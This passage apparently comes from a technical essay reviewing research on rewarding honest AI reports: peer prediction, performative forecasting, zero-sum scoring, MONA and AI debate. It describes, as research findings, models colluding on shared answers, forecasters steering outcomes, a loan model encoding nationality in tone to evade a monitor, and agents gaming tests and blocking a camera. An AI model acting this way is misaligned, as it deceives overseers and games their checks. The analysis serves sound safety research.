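The reward is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant serves as source and target in turn without knowing which role it has, and only its rewards as source count. Unlike debate, which uses a second model as an opponent, this method only requires the other participants to answer the question. The logarithmic score measures how well the expert predicts the target's answer, not how confident a model is in its own.

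The expert first reads three earlier questions with the answers the source and target gave, so it can learn how each tends to respond. The researchers then measure the probability the expert assigns to the target's actual text.

Suppose two models judge whether pieces of code are correct. Each privately concludes "yes" half the time, and their conclusions agree 80 percent of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5. After seeing an honest answer from the source, it gives a probability of 0.8 to the target answering the same way and 0.2 to the target answering the opposite way. The source gains ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats when the two answers agree and loses ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats when they differ. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats.

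The table compares this with other strategies. The result depends on whether the expert takes the answers at face value or has worked out each participant's habits.

| Source | Target | Expert takes answers at face value | Expert knows the participants' habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always "yes" | Honest | −0.22 | 0 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | Honest | −0.64 | 0.19 |
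| Swaps "yes" and "no" | Swaps "yes" and "no" | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always "yes" | Always "yes" | 0.47 | 0 |

An expert that learns participants' habits stops rewarding empty answers, but it also stops penalizing consistent lies. A lone liar loses 0.64 only while the expert believes it. If the expert knows that the liar swaps its answers, it can reverse them, and the liar then scores as well as an honest source. Two participants that always say "yes" score very well if the expert takes them at face value, because each "yes" seems to help predict the next. Once the expert notices the pattern, they score zero, because it can predict the target's answer unaided.

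### What "maximum payoff" leaves open

Qiu and colleagues prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for all participants and experts to be honest, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same probabilities and that in equilibrium the expert interprets each answer correctly. A source's expected reward is then the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reduces uncertainty about the other. A source that changes its answer before reporting it may lose some of this information but can't add any, so vague and constant answers earn less than honest ones.

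Swapping "yes" and "no" loses no information, so two participants that always swap also score 0.19. The theorem therefore rules out any equilibrium that scores higher than honesty, but it allows others that score the same. A few questions with known answers would reveal a participant that always swaps, but not one that swaps only when no one can check its answers.

The theorem also considers only strategies in which a participant's report depends on its own conclusion about the question. Suppose two copies of a model ignore the code and say "yes" only when the programmer sounds hopeful, which is half the time. Their answers always agree. If the expert knows this but can't recognise a hopeful programmer, the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.5 to 1. The reward is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats, more than three times the honest reward.

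Copies of one model wouldn't need to communicate to behave like this, because they learned the same habits from the same training. The reward favours anything the participants have in common and the expert lacks. This may be an understanding of the code, but it may also be an idea of what programmers like to hear.

### Different starting beliefs

The shared prior assumption is that all participants and experts begin with the same probabilities for every combination of answers the participants might give. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They consider it unrealistic because developers may train models on different data.

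Their second theorem replaces it. Each participant and expert now has its own prior, drawn independently from one population of priors. If there are enough of both, honesty is approximately an equilibrium, in that no participant expects to gain more than a small amount ε by lying alone. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

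Here I₀ limits how strongly two answers can be associated, L₀ limits how far the priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. A lie that would fool one expert is less useful against a large and varied group of experts.

In the code example, I₀ is about 0.92. If some agents initially consider "yes" 1.5 times as likely as others do, L₀ is about 0.41. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires more than 800 participants and the same number of experts. It would still allow a liar to gain up to 0.1, about half the honest reward. The proof refers to a version of the condition with ε² in place of ε, which makes the required numbers grow even faster as ε shrinks.

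The training experiment used four participants and one expert. The participants were copies of one model, so they weren't independent draws from a varied population, and adding more copies wouldn't have changed that. The theorem therefore gives little assurance about the experiment, so the evidence has to come from the results.

### Repairing a dishonest model

Qiu and colleagues collected about 37,000 questions from existing tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and law, and set aside the answer keys. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, served as participants, and one was told to answer deceptively. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller.

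The researchers first trained the 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore it with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in a pair. They used 120,000 pairs, each with a preferred answer that had a high peer prediction score and another that had a low score. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when the pairs were based on another model's direct grades of the answers, even when this judge was a 7B model.

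Such a small expert provided a useful training signal, which is impressive. But three of the four participants were answering honestly, and the researchers fixed the pairs in advance, so the model could not try new answers, see how the expert scored them and find an exploit, as the models trained with unsafe confidence rewards did. The researchers also measured accuracy, so the result shows that the model returned to truthful answers on questions it could already answer. It doesn't test what happens when the model's own belief differs from its peers' usual answers.

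### Why a weaker expert may do better

Another set of experiments tested whether the scores could distinguish honest participants from copies instructed to deceive. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. Peer prediction identified deception better as the participants grew relative to the expert, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge.

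Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone has to rely on witnesses, so an honest witness helps a great deal and a misleading one does a lot of damage. The gap between the two witnesses' scores is therefore wider than it would be with a juror who could work out the answer alone and gains little from either, which makes the dishonest witness easier to spot.

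The same pattern appears in how well the scores predict whether an answer is correct. The table gives correlations for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
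| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The researchers point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are often low even when a score is useful. The negative correlations with the largest experts are more worrying, because they mean that wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The advantage of weak experts is also uneven. When Qwen2.5-7B was the participant, its honest version outscored its deceptive version on 80 percent of questions with a 0.5B expert, 44 percent with a 3B expert and 74 percent with a 7B expert from the same family. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so a developer still needs some answer key.

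The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The poor results may arise partly because the expert predicts whole answers of several hundred words, in which the reasoning takes up far more text than the conclusion. A source might therefore earn some of its reward by helping the expert predict the target's wording.

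### When most participants lie

To test whether peer prediction simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's, Qiu and colleagues used participants from different model families, half of them honest and half deceptive, and found the same advantage for weaker experts. The advantage also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human approval rather than through instructions to deceive.

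The scores still depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four Llama participants and a 7B expert, honest participants scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive participants scored higher when there were two or three of them. With a 360M expert, honest participants usually scored higher, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

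The researchers also tested whether one participant would score higher if it became deceptive while the others stayed the same. With the 360M expert, honesty earned a higher score on average in every group they tried, which supports the theorem about lone liars. But a developer who trains several copies of a model changes all of them together, so a gain from shared lying could still influence training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover such collusion.

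### Thinking about what the others will say

A model can learn from peer prediction rewards without understanding them, just as Miller's buyers can leave the arithmetic to the operator. But a model that reads about the scoring in its instructions may start reasoning about its peers. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) examines the results of such reasoning when the rule simply rewards agreement.

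Waggoner and Chen's main example is a game in which two people label the same picture and score when their labels match. Someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. They prove that such rules have an equilibrium in which players answer from common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that both know, and so on. They also prove that no mechanism without an answer key can guarantee an equilibrium based on more than this unless it makes assumptions about what the players know. Miller's operator can elicit more than common knowledge because it knows how the buyers' experiences are related.

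Suppose two models review programs, and we want to see whether they would reason their way to the common-knowledge answer. Forty percent of programs are faulty, 35 percent work but are written in an unusual style, and 25 percent work and look familiar. Model 1 can always tell whether a program works, but it doesn't notice style. Model 2 recognises the familiar programs but can't tell the unusual ones from the faulty ones. The probabilities are from Waggoner and Chen's counterexample, which uses abstract states.

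First suppose that each model states the probability that the program works and is penalized by the squared difference between the two reports. Each model then does best by reporting what it expects the other to report. Model 1's honest reports are 0 for faulty programs and 1 for working ones. If Model 2 responds to these, and Model 1 responds in turn, Model 1's reports become 0.47 and 0.69. After another round, they are 0.57 and 0.62. Both models' reports approach the common-knowledge answer of 0.60, the share of all programs that work. Waggoner and Chen prove that reports always converge this way when players report a mean under this kind of scoring.

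Now suppose the models must answer "yes" or "no" and earn a point if they agree. Model 2 honestly answers "no" to anything that may be faulty, since a fault is slightly more likely than an unusual style. When Model 1 sees a working program, it assigns a probability of 0.58 to Model 2 answering "no", so it answers "no" too. Model 2 then has nothing to gain by ever answering "yes". Both end up answering "no" to every program, including familiar ones that both recognize as working, although 60 percent of programs work. Waggoner and Chen show that no rule of this type can ensure that models asked for the most likely value or the median converge to the common-knowledge answer.

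They find the result for means encouraging. But even in that case, Model 1 starts with the right answer to every question, and its reasoning leads it to a report that reveals none of those answers. When models are rewarded for agreement, one that doesn't predict its peer's report is more honest than one that carries this reasoning to its conclusion.

### Learning from rewards

Waggoner and Chen's players reason in advance and don't learn from results. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two agents that adjust their behaviour over many rounds. In their mechanism, an agent gains a point if its report matches the other's on the same task and loses a point if it matches the other's on the previous task. For balanced signals that agree 80 percent of the time, two honest agents earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points per round on average, and so do two agents that swap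 their answers. An agent that always gives the same answer earns 0, and one that swaps while the other is honest earns −0.3.

Economists often assume that a learner has no regret, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well on average as it would have with the best fixed option. Having no regret isn't enough to make agents honest. Feng and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that bases payments on a fixed number of recent rounds, two agents can have no regret while following a prearranged sequence of answers that ignores what they observe.

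Learners do converge if they track how much each option would have earned so far and increasingly choose the one with the highest total. Here, the totals for constant answers stay between −1 and 1, while the totals for honesty and swapping are always equal and opposite. If one agent mostly reports honestly and the other mostly swaps, both lose points until one changes. Once both favour the same option, each makes that option score higher for the other. With probability 1, they both settle on honesty or both settle on swapping. Feng and colleagues count both outcomes as "truthful convergence", because nobody can tell which one occurred from the reports alone.

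The revised paper adds a condition to this theorem, after Sergey Alexeev found a problem with the published claim. As one option pulls ahead, the learner's chance of choosing another must fall quickly enough. Without this condition, that chance still tends to zero, but the proof doesn't show that the learner ever stops choosing other options. The revision also notes that the original simulations don't confirm the theorem, because they used signals that don't meet its assumptions.

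In each round, these learners get feedback on what every option would have earned, while a language model during training usually receives a reward only for the answers it gave. The learners also have only two possible observations per task, and whether they converge with more is still an open problem.

A language model has already learned to use "yes" to mean yes, which should favour honesty over a complete swap. But it may also have learned to reassure hopeful programmers, and answering according to the programmer's mood isn't one of the theorem's four options (honesty, swapping, always "yes" and always "no"). If half of programmers sound hopeful, two copies that answer by mood always agree on the same task and agree with the previous answer half the time. They therefore earn 0.5 points per round, compared with the 0.3 they would get by reporting what they believe about the code.

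## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The Brier score makes honesty optimal only if the report doesn't affect the outcome, but forecasts often do when people read and act on them. Researchers call such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of credit scoring, where customers may rearrange their finances to suit the model that predicts whether they will repay. The claim in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) that all predictions about people are performative is probably too strong, since a forecast that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, but forecasts are usually made for someone to use.

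### A forecaster that steers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that when the newspaper publishes a probability p, the run happens with probability

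q = 0.1 + 0.7p.

A forecast is self-consistent if it is still right after people react to it, so that p = q. Here the only such forecast is 1/3. It is also the only honest one for a forecaster that knows how readers will react, because if it published any other number, it would not believe its own forecast.

The expected Brier penalty is still (p − q)² + q(1 − q), but the second term now depends on the forecaster's report.

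| Report | Real probability of a run | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.184 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 0.625 | 0.54 | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.200 |

The honest report does worse than either extreme. A forecaster that takes its influence into account will report 0 percent while believing that the probability is 10 percent. The report is off by only ten percentage points, but it also lowers the real probability from 33 percent to 10 percent.

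The bank's customers may welcome that, but if the same numbers described a new company's chance of finding investors, the forecaster would improve its score by ruining the company's prospects. The score favours predictable outcomes, whether good or bad. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can give experts a reason to manipulate the world. The same preference for predictable outcomes rewarded absurd answers when Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier penalty alone.

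### How far the best report can stray

Let s be the forecaster's influence, meaning how much the real probability rises for each unit increase in the report (0.7 in the example). As p increases, the expected penalty changes at the rate

2(p − q) + s(1 − 2p).

The first term pulls the report towards the real probability, and the second is the incentive to steer. At the honest report of 1/3, the first term is zero and the second is 0.23, so the forecaster can lower its penalty by lowering its report. The incentive to steer is zero only if the forecaster has no influence on the outcome or reports 1/2.

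Switching to another scoring rule wouldn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one forecast is self-consistent and some other report scores better. They also show that if the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the highest-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

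Under the Brier score, when there are two possible outcomes, the report with the best expected score differs from the real probability by at most s/2. An influence of s = 0.2 therefore allows an error of up to ten percentage points. The error reaches that limit if the real probability is q = 0.7 + 0.2p, where p is the report. The honest report is then 0.875, but the best one is 1, which makes the real probability 0.9. When the influence is constant and greater than one half, as in the bank example, the best report under the Brier score is always 0 or 1.

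The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22s. In the bank example, it leads the forecaster to report about 4 percent when the real probability is about 13 percent, so it still rewards considerable steering.

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which makes these rules impractical. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars when the probability is near 2/3 and a few cents when it is near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

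In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear influence, the best report under the Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the real probabilities and 0.15 away from the self-consistent forecast, measured as straight-line distances across all five probabilities together. The simulations show that large errors are possible without strange assumptions, but real influence is unlikely to resemble random numbers, so these results don't indicate how large the errors would be for actual forecasts.

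### Correcting a forecaster that doesn't steer

Suppose the forecaster treats the real probability as fixed. It publishes a forecast, learns how often runs followed, and adopts that frequency as its next forecast. Its next four forecasts are 0.10, 0.17, 0.22 and 0.25 if it starts from 0, and 0.80, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.49 if it starts from 1. Each correction removes 30 percent of the remaining distance to 1/3, so ten corrections starting from 0 bring the forecast to 0.324. This process converges if the influence is always smaller than 1 in size.

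Small adjustments also work if training follows only the accuracy term, 2(p − q), and ignores the report's effect on q. Reinforcement learning on the score includes that effect. Low forecasts are followed by fewer runs and lower penalties, so training reinforces them even though nobody intended to reward forecasts for influencing the outcome.

Short lookahead restores honesty here, provided the limit is in the forecaster's objective. The forecaster may know a great deal about banks and depositors, but it gets no credit for making the outcome easier to predict.

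Correction doesn't determine which honest forecast the process reaches when there are several. In the original bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues use

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has self-consistent forecasts at 10, 60 and 90 percent. A forecaster that starts at 55 percent and repeatedly corrects itself ends at 10 percent, while one that starts at 65 percent ends at 90 percent. Both finish with honest and accurate forecasts, but in one case the bank will probably collapse. Oesterheld and colleagues think it is safer for the starting point to settle this than for the forecaster to choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve some goal. Someone still has to choose the starting point, or make sure that the only self-consistent forecast is an acceptable one.

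### Forecasting what would follow from each action

Sometimes there is no self-consistent forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many COVID cases is above one half, and distancing is certain to prevent them. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the real probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. A forecaster that kept correcting its forecast would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

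The problem disappears if the forecaster makes a separate forecast for each action. It can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and both forecasts are right whatever the policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

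Even when a correct forecast exists, a different one may earn a higher expected score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm, restated here with two projects. The first succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. A manager will choose the project with the higher forecast, and the forecaster earns a logarithmic score for the chosen project only. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks the first project and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first project has a probability of only 0.2, the manager picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict. The expected score rises to −0.56, and the false forecast goes unpenalized because the first project is never scored.

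Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this setting. One of their remedies is to score an estimate of the gap between the forecast, p, and the probability it brings about, q. The expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), and this remedy drops the second term, which rewards steering. Suppose two similar banks face the same forecast and have outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 1 for a run and 0 for none. If the outcomes are independent, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages exactly (p − q)². A forecaster penalised by this amount has no reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast to another. But this method needs two independent outcomes for every forecast, and a single bank supplies only one.

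### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and make their rewards add up to zero. With two, each one's reward is its own score minus the other's. If one steers the manager towards a predictable project, the other also finds that project easier to predict, so neither gains an advantage.

Suppose one forecaster again claims that the first project has a 20 percent chance, while the other honestly says 50 percent. In one version of Hudson's scheme, the manager believes the most favourable forecast for each project and so chooses the first. The honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, so the liar loses by 0.22. Overstating the second project's chances doesn't help the liar either. The manager might choose that project, but then the liar would face an honest rival with a more accurate forecast of it.

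Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this scheme the manager chooses the project they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and both forecasters report honestly on that project. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. Collusion could raise both forecasters' scores under peer prediction, whereas here one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. But two copies with the same mistaken belief would both score zero, as would two honest and accurate forecasters.

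The main theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Forecasts about rejected projects also go largely unchecked unless the manager sometimes picks at random from the projects they are willing to risk.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary training that took the model's influence into account, the model became better at predicting whichever action was chosen and worse at predicting the actions overall, because it learned to steer the choice. Zero-sum training improved both kinds of accuracy. It also reduced steering in models that had already learned it, and did so fastest when the two competing forecasts came from the same model with different parts randomly switched off. When the two forecasts were identical, the result was much the same as training that ignored the model's influence, as expected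 if competition cancels the incentive to steer.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The same idea applies to a system that takes several steps. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. It is particularly hard to detect when an early step looks harmless and raises the reward only later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a training method to prevent this multi-step reward hacking, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

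Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action according to the reward it earns now plus all the rewards that follow. MONA drops the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer may look far ahead, but must judge the action without seeing its results. The agent can therefore learn long plans that the overseer understands and approves of, but training doesn't reward plans whose advantage shows only in their results.

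Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less reward, but its code did better on the hidden tests.

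The loan environment is more relevant to honest reports. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way did not mention it but learned to hint at it through tone, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The MONA model achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

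An accident suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers mistakenly rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still encoded it in the tone, so the reward for correct decisions was enough to produce the hidden message. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment is a small grid where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Agents trained with longer horizons were more likely to block it. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking.

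### Where the approval comes from

MONA stops working if the approval depends on results. In the loan environment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its success as the approval for the rewritten application. Hacking returned because the model learned to put hints in the text that the fixed copy would respond to.

An overseer that only predicts results, even accurately, can reward the behaviour that MONA is meant to prevent if it predicts the reward instead of what the designer wants. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer that consults a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each action will turn out. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the application without knowing why the forecast was high.

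Having people judge every step is expensive, so a practical version would probably use a trained model as the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid environment. In the original team's released data, an ordinarily trained agent hacked 91.5 percent of the time, while a MONA agent with perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward.

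The best of these agents never hacked either, but it did what was intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems right, since these runs had at most 3,072 training steps and the original work used about a million. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat at it, so we can't tell from the pilot whether a learned overseer would remain safe with enough training to make the agent useful.

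### For and against short-sighted objectives

The best argument for MONA is that nobody has to detect reward hacking for it to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, even if it knows how. The usual remedy is to penalise bad behaviour that a monitor catches, but this can also train a model to avoid being caught. The researchers compare this remedy to a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

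An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time for this reason, except perhaps where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They considered reward hacking detectable and the risks limited at that point. A developer whose competitors train on results would also have a commercial reason not to use MONA.

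A short-sighted objective ignores useful later rewards along with harmful ones. For example, a later audit can't discourage a false answer if the developer doesn't apply the penalty to that earlier answer. The overseer has to anticipate the audit and withhold approval from the false answer when the model gives it.

Short-sighted training also may not produce a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it. A language model trained only to predict the next word can still write a coherent paragraph, so its behaviour can extend well beyond the step that training scored. They cite a 2020 essay in which Richard Ngo questions the value of short-sighted training because a model might learn to pursue goals of its own while it runs. If developers give a model a lasting character, it might also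 carry out hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

In reply, Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent has no reason to learn obscure long-term strategies that bring no extra reward, and that such strategies will probably put it at some disadvantage, so training would tend to remove them. This argument is persuasive when the strategy interferes with the rewarded steps. But a model disposed to plan ahead only in situations that never come up in training has no such disadvantage, and the reward would not push training to change that disposition.

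A developer might train a forecaster entirely on past events, which its forecasts can't affect. On those questions, a forecaster that reports its beliefs gives the same answers as one that looks for the highest-scoring report, so both earn the same scores. Hudson warns that the trained model could turn out to be the second kind once it makes forecasts that people act on. Developers could also end up with a forecaster that steers events if the model learns to search for high-scoring reports, or if they keep whichever of several forecasters has scored best, since one that makes its own forecasts come true will look more accurate.

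When a programmer asks whether some code is correct, MONA would help if the model had taken earlier steps to make a "yes" look justified, such as writing trivial tests. It would not help if the model said "yes" just because programmers like to hear it, since that takes only one step and an overseer who also likes to hear "yes" will reward it with approval.

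## Debate between models with limited computation

An overseer who likes to hear that the code is fine needs someone with a reason to point out its faults, and debate gives this job to a second model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a scheme in which one model answers a question, another disputes the answer, and a judge who may know far less than either decides who won. The winner gains what the loser loses, as with Hudson's competing forecasters, and developers train both models on these rewards.

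*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate that would suit a programmer. In such a debate, one model might submit a large change to a program, and a second might object that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second then disputes only one step, a call to a library, because the installed version of the library doesn't match its documentation. The judge only has to check which version is installed.

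Only the first model's answer is meant to be an honest report. The second model is rewarded for successful objections, whether or not it believes the answer is wrong.

### Why the truth wins under perfect play

Suppose the first model claims that a calculation of about a million steps gives a certain result. It states where the calculation stood halfway through, and its opponent chooses which half to dispute. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds one step is left for the judge to check. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error at every split, so the opponent can always choose a half that contains one. If the result and all the intermediate points are right, there is no error for the opponent to find. The first model therefore does best by giving the right answer, even though the judge checks only one step.

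The 2018 paper uses complexity theory to show that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE problems can be solved with memory limited in the same way, but solving them may take exponentially long.

The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computation. At the first split, the opponent has to know which half of the calculation contains the error, and no real system could work that out for a long enough calculation. A winning strategy would still exist, but the opponent couldn't find it. Irving and colleagues also warned that the training process could be unsafe even if its end point were good. At that stage they had tried only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

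### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates between people, with human judges. They found that the debater who was wrong could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into 1,000 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The honest debater, the one arguing for the true answer, knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If it picks a range at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the one that contains a factor, and then it faces the same problem inside that range.

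The honest debater could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument, and a judge who checks a few steps will almost certainly find nothing wrong in either case.

If an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks a single step at random, the false answer it supports wins 99.9 percent of the time. A true answer with a sound argument always wins, so its expected reward is higher, but only by a thousandth of the reward for winning. Developers would have to run about 1,000 debates to see the judge find the flaw once. A slight preference among judges for answers they want to hear would outweigh this difference in reward.

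Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example itself to be a problem, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. They are more worried about physics questions, such as one about icebergs. For every physics question they were studying, it seemed possible to construct dishonest arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

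The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim implies the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, it either is defending a true claim or has collected enough false claims to support its answer easily. Limited reasoning often makes lies harder to construct, but a dishonest debater using this method doesn't need to know which of its claims are false, so a limit that affects both sides equally helps it.

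Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They think no such argument exists for many important decisions. For example, long experience may justify an expert in being 90 percent confident, even if the expert can't write down reasons a layperson could check step by step.

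Barnes and Christiano did solve some other problems, including one with debaters who stated probabilities. When the win went to whichever debater's probability was closer to the outcome, a debater who claimed 99.99 percent would beat one who honestly said 98 percent in 98 out of 100 cases. They therefore scored such claims with a proper scoring rule and rewarded the average score instead of the number of wins.

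### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for rules under which the honest side needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if the dishonest side has no limit. They describe a task as a procedure of T steps, some of which consult human judgment. The simplest version of their debate has three stages:

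1. The first model writes out all T steps.
2. Its opponent names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone.

The opponent can find any error by repeating the procedure's T steps, so it never faces a problem harder than the original task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side always wins if people judge the same question the same way every time. The honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the procedure is. The rules also let the debaters and the judge cross-examine separate copies of a model, which can't coordinate their answers.

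Since human judgments vary, a second version uses probabilities. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study it considers flawed. It states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would agree about the flaw. The two debaters jointly produce a random number that neither controls, and use it to settle the step according to the stated probability. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and challenge the probability. The judge then polls human raters, and the first model wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. If the opponent never challenges a probability, the result of the last step stands.

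Small errors in these probabilities can add up. The theorem therefore requires a limit K on the procedure's sensitivity. If the probability of every human judgment changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer must change by less than Kε. The honest side then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with T.

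This condition excludes some of the cases the paper is meant for. Its opening example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses, each counting as one step, and is sound only if every clause is. If the chance that a rater approves each clause falls from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance that the whole contract passes falls from 100 to 37 percent, so K is more than 600. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the method saves work only when K is well below the square root of T, which is about 32 here.

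A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. With K = 1 and the constants in the printed protocol, checking one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings, because the stated probability must be accurate to within about 1/600. These constants are probably far from the best possible, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

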